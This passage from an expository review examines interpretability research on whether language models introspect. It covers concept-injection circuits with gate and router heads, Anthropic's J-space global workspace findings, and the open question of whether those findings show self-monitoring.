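| Gemma 3 12B | 23.8 | 80.7 | 73.7 |

The last column shows that information about the location is usually not enough to produce a report if the gate heads behave as they do without an injection. In another experiment, Zou and colleagues took a run without an injection and replaced the gate heads' values with those from an injection at one word, and the router heads' values with those from an injection at a different word. The models named the router heads' word in 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' word in 3% to 5%.

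They reply to Singh and colleagues that anomaly detection isn't an alternative to introspection, because detecting an internal change can meet Lindsey's four criteria. The fourth requires that the model not translate the change directly into words. They think the gate heads show that the model meets this criterion, because it processes the location and then controls whether to express it.

The conclusion seems too strong. If a model were asked "Which of these ten words is French, or is there none?", it might well also use two steps to determine whether there is a French word and which one it is, but its answer would be about the words. Having two steps rules out a simple translation, but it doesn't make either step second-order. A useful test would be to ask the models this question and reset the same gate heads. If the models stopped naming the French word, the heads would be used generally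 for choosing between "none" and an item on a list. If they still named it, the heads would at least be specialized for reports about alterations.

Zou and colleagues also argue that their circuit can't be a generic anomaly detector, which should respond to any large enough disturbance. When they replaced the concept vectors with random vectors of the same length, the models reported alterations no more often than when nothing had been altered. Qwen found the altered word in 0.8% of trials, Llama in 6.7% and Gemma in none.

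This counts against a detector that responds to everything, but a first-order detector can be selective, like a smoke alarm that doesn't go off for steam. The researchers had also selected the 300 concepts in the models' vocabulary that the models located best. Well-located concepts produced changes only 1.1 to 1.2 times as large as poorly located ones did, but the gate heads' queries, which determine what the heads look for, picked up the changes 1.2 to 1.8 times as strongly. The heads seem tuned to certain kinds of content. They don't just respond to out-of-place words, because the models found the right position in at most about 11% of trials when the researchers wrote the concept word into the list instead of injecting it. The heads may be responding to two concepts at a position where ordinary text would have one, and that could be an oddity in the model's representation of the text.

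Little is known about how this circuit does on the three tests. The researchers suggest testing whether the gate heads contribute to free-form reports and respond to other kinds of alteration. The experiments measured only the heads' effect on the model's answer, not on anything else the model might do with the signal. As with Gemma 3 27B, the report was the whole task, so the task included no other behavior that could continue without the report.

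### A small set of reportable patterns

Anthropic took a different approach in July 2026. Instead of tracing one kind of report, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for everything in Claude's hidden states that it could put into words. They started from how a small change to the hidden state at layer *ℓ* and position *t* affects the final layer at that position and every later position *t′*. They averaged this effect over positions and over a thousand texts:

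$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

Multiplying a hidden state by this matrix and applying the output head gives a list of words that the state tends to make the model output, now or later. Each word in the vocabulary therefore has its own direction at each layer. The J-space is the set of states one can build from a few of these directions. It accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the hidden states.

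Researchers tested the J-space's role in reports by asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Before the answer, "soccer" was near the top of the list, and when they replaced the soccer direction with the rugby direction, the model said "rugby". They repeated this with many categories, using concept vectors split into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. Swapping the part inside the J-space put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 5%, although it made up about 93% of the vector's variance. Similarly, when they injected concepts, the part inside the J-space led the model to name the concept, while the remainder rarely did. They measured this at the point in the answer where the concept's name belongs, so the result bears more on naming an injected thought than on detecting one.

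Instructions also affect the J-space. When the researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" appeared in the list, along with words such as "thinking" and "imagery". When they told it to work out 3² − 2 during the same task, "nine" and then "seven" appeared in its later layers.

The model can also call up on request the patterns it can report, but reports and control don't always change together. In one experiment, the model read a passage that mentioned croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, and was told either to name the country or to name a different one. Removing the direction for "France" in the early J-space layers barely affected naming the country, but made the model fail to avoid "France" about five times as often. Removing it in later layers made the model less likely to say "France" under either instruction.

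On the three tests, the J-space does far better than either injection circuit. It supports reports of a chosen item, of an injected concept and of experience, and many other computations use its contents. Claude answers "8" when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, but it answers "6" if someone replaces "spider" with "ant" in the J-space. Removing the strongest J-space directions at every position brought accuracy on such two-step questions close to zero at the highest setting, while the model classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before.

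Yet most of what the J-space contains is about the world. Its clearest dissociation between a report and a task comes from passages in Spanish. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, Claude called the passage French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in its language, but it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The report was wrong while Claude could still do a closely related task, as Singh and colleagues would want, and the report was about text. Such a dissociation shows that the report depends on something the task doesn't need, but it can't show that this something is about the model.

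Claude's descriptions of experience also show no special tie to Claude itself. Removing part of the J-space made its accounts of its own stream of consciousness flat and mechanical, and did the same to its description of a person waiting by the phone for bad news. A model can therefore be able to report something without representing it as its own. For example, it can have "soccer" available for the sentence "I was thinking of soccer" without having any state that represents soccer as something it is thinking of.

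### Signs of self-monitoring

The name "global workspace" comes from a theory of the brain that the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache helped develop. According to the theory, many specialized processes run separately, and people become aware of information when it enters a shared workspace that the other processes can read. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues distinguish this general availability from self-monitoring, in which a system gathers information about itself. They think the J-space has the first property, but see only preliminary signs of the second. They recommend testing whether it encodes the model's confidence, its errors and the limits of its knowledge.

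Gurnee and colleagues found some possible examples of self-monitoring. They asked Claude to choose between options on which reasonable people disagree, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food, and then wrote the start of its answer for it, using the option it had rejected. The word "BUT" became prominent in the J-space, much more than when they made it choose its preferred option or state a factual error. This looks like a comparison between the answer and the model's own preference. But Claude went on to argue for the imposed option in 88% of cases. It went along with factual errors, and with answers that got another person's preferences wrong, only 3% of the time, and otherwise corrected itself or stopped. If the "BUT" is an objection, it has little effect on what the model does next.

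Another candidate appeared when Anthropic's researchers told Claude not to think about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it copied a sentence. The concept nearly always appeared in the J-space anyway. A word beginning with "fail" also appeared in 93% of these trials, and "damn" in 82%. Before post-training, the figures were 17% for "fail" words and 30% for "damn". Neither kind of word ever appeared when Claude was told to think about the concept. In a summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic writes that it is "as though Claude is recognizing its own lapse". The researchers are more careful in the full study, noting that the instruction itself might produce these words whether or not the suppression fails. Because suppression nearly always failed, they had few successes to compare.

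### A label is not yet a content

The names researchers give to parts of a circuit can make its meaning look more settled than it is. Another language model labeled Gemma's features after reading the 20 passages that most activated each one. The label "tokens preceding emphatic 'no' responses" therefore summarizes some web text, and we can't infer from it what the feature represents, if anything, when someone has injected "garlic". Zou and colleagues add that a transcoder is a separately trained approximation, so its features may not exactly match the model's own computation. The attention heads they study are part of the model, but the name "gate head" describes what happens when an experimenter changes the head's output.

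The J-space has a similar problem. Its directions get their labels from the words they make the model more likely to say, and many different states can make the same word more likely. "Damn" could come from a state that represents the model's own failure to suppress a thought, a strict instruction, or a situation that would annoy the sort of character the model plays.

Two experiments could narrow this down. The first would keep the instruction not to think about the bridge but erase the bridge from the model's hidden states as it copies the sentence. If "damn" disappeared, it would depend on the lapse and not only on the instruction. The second would have the model read about a man who can't stop thinking about a bridge. If "damn" appeared just as strongly, the state behind it would represent a failure to control one's thoughts, but not whose failure it was.
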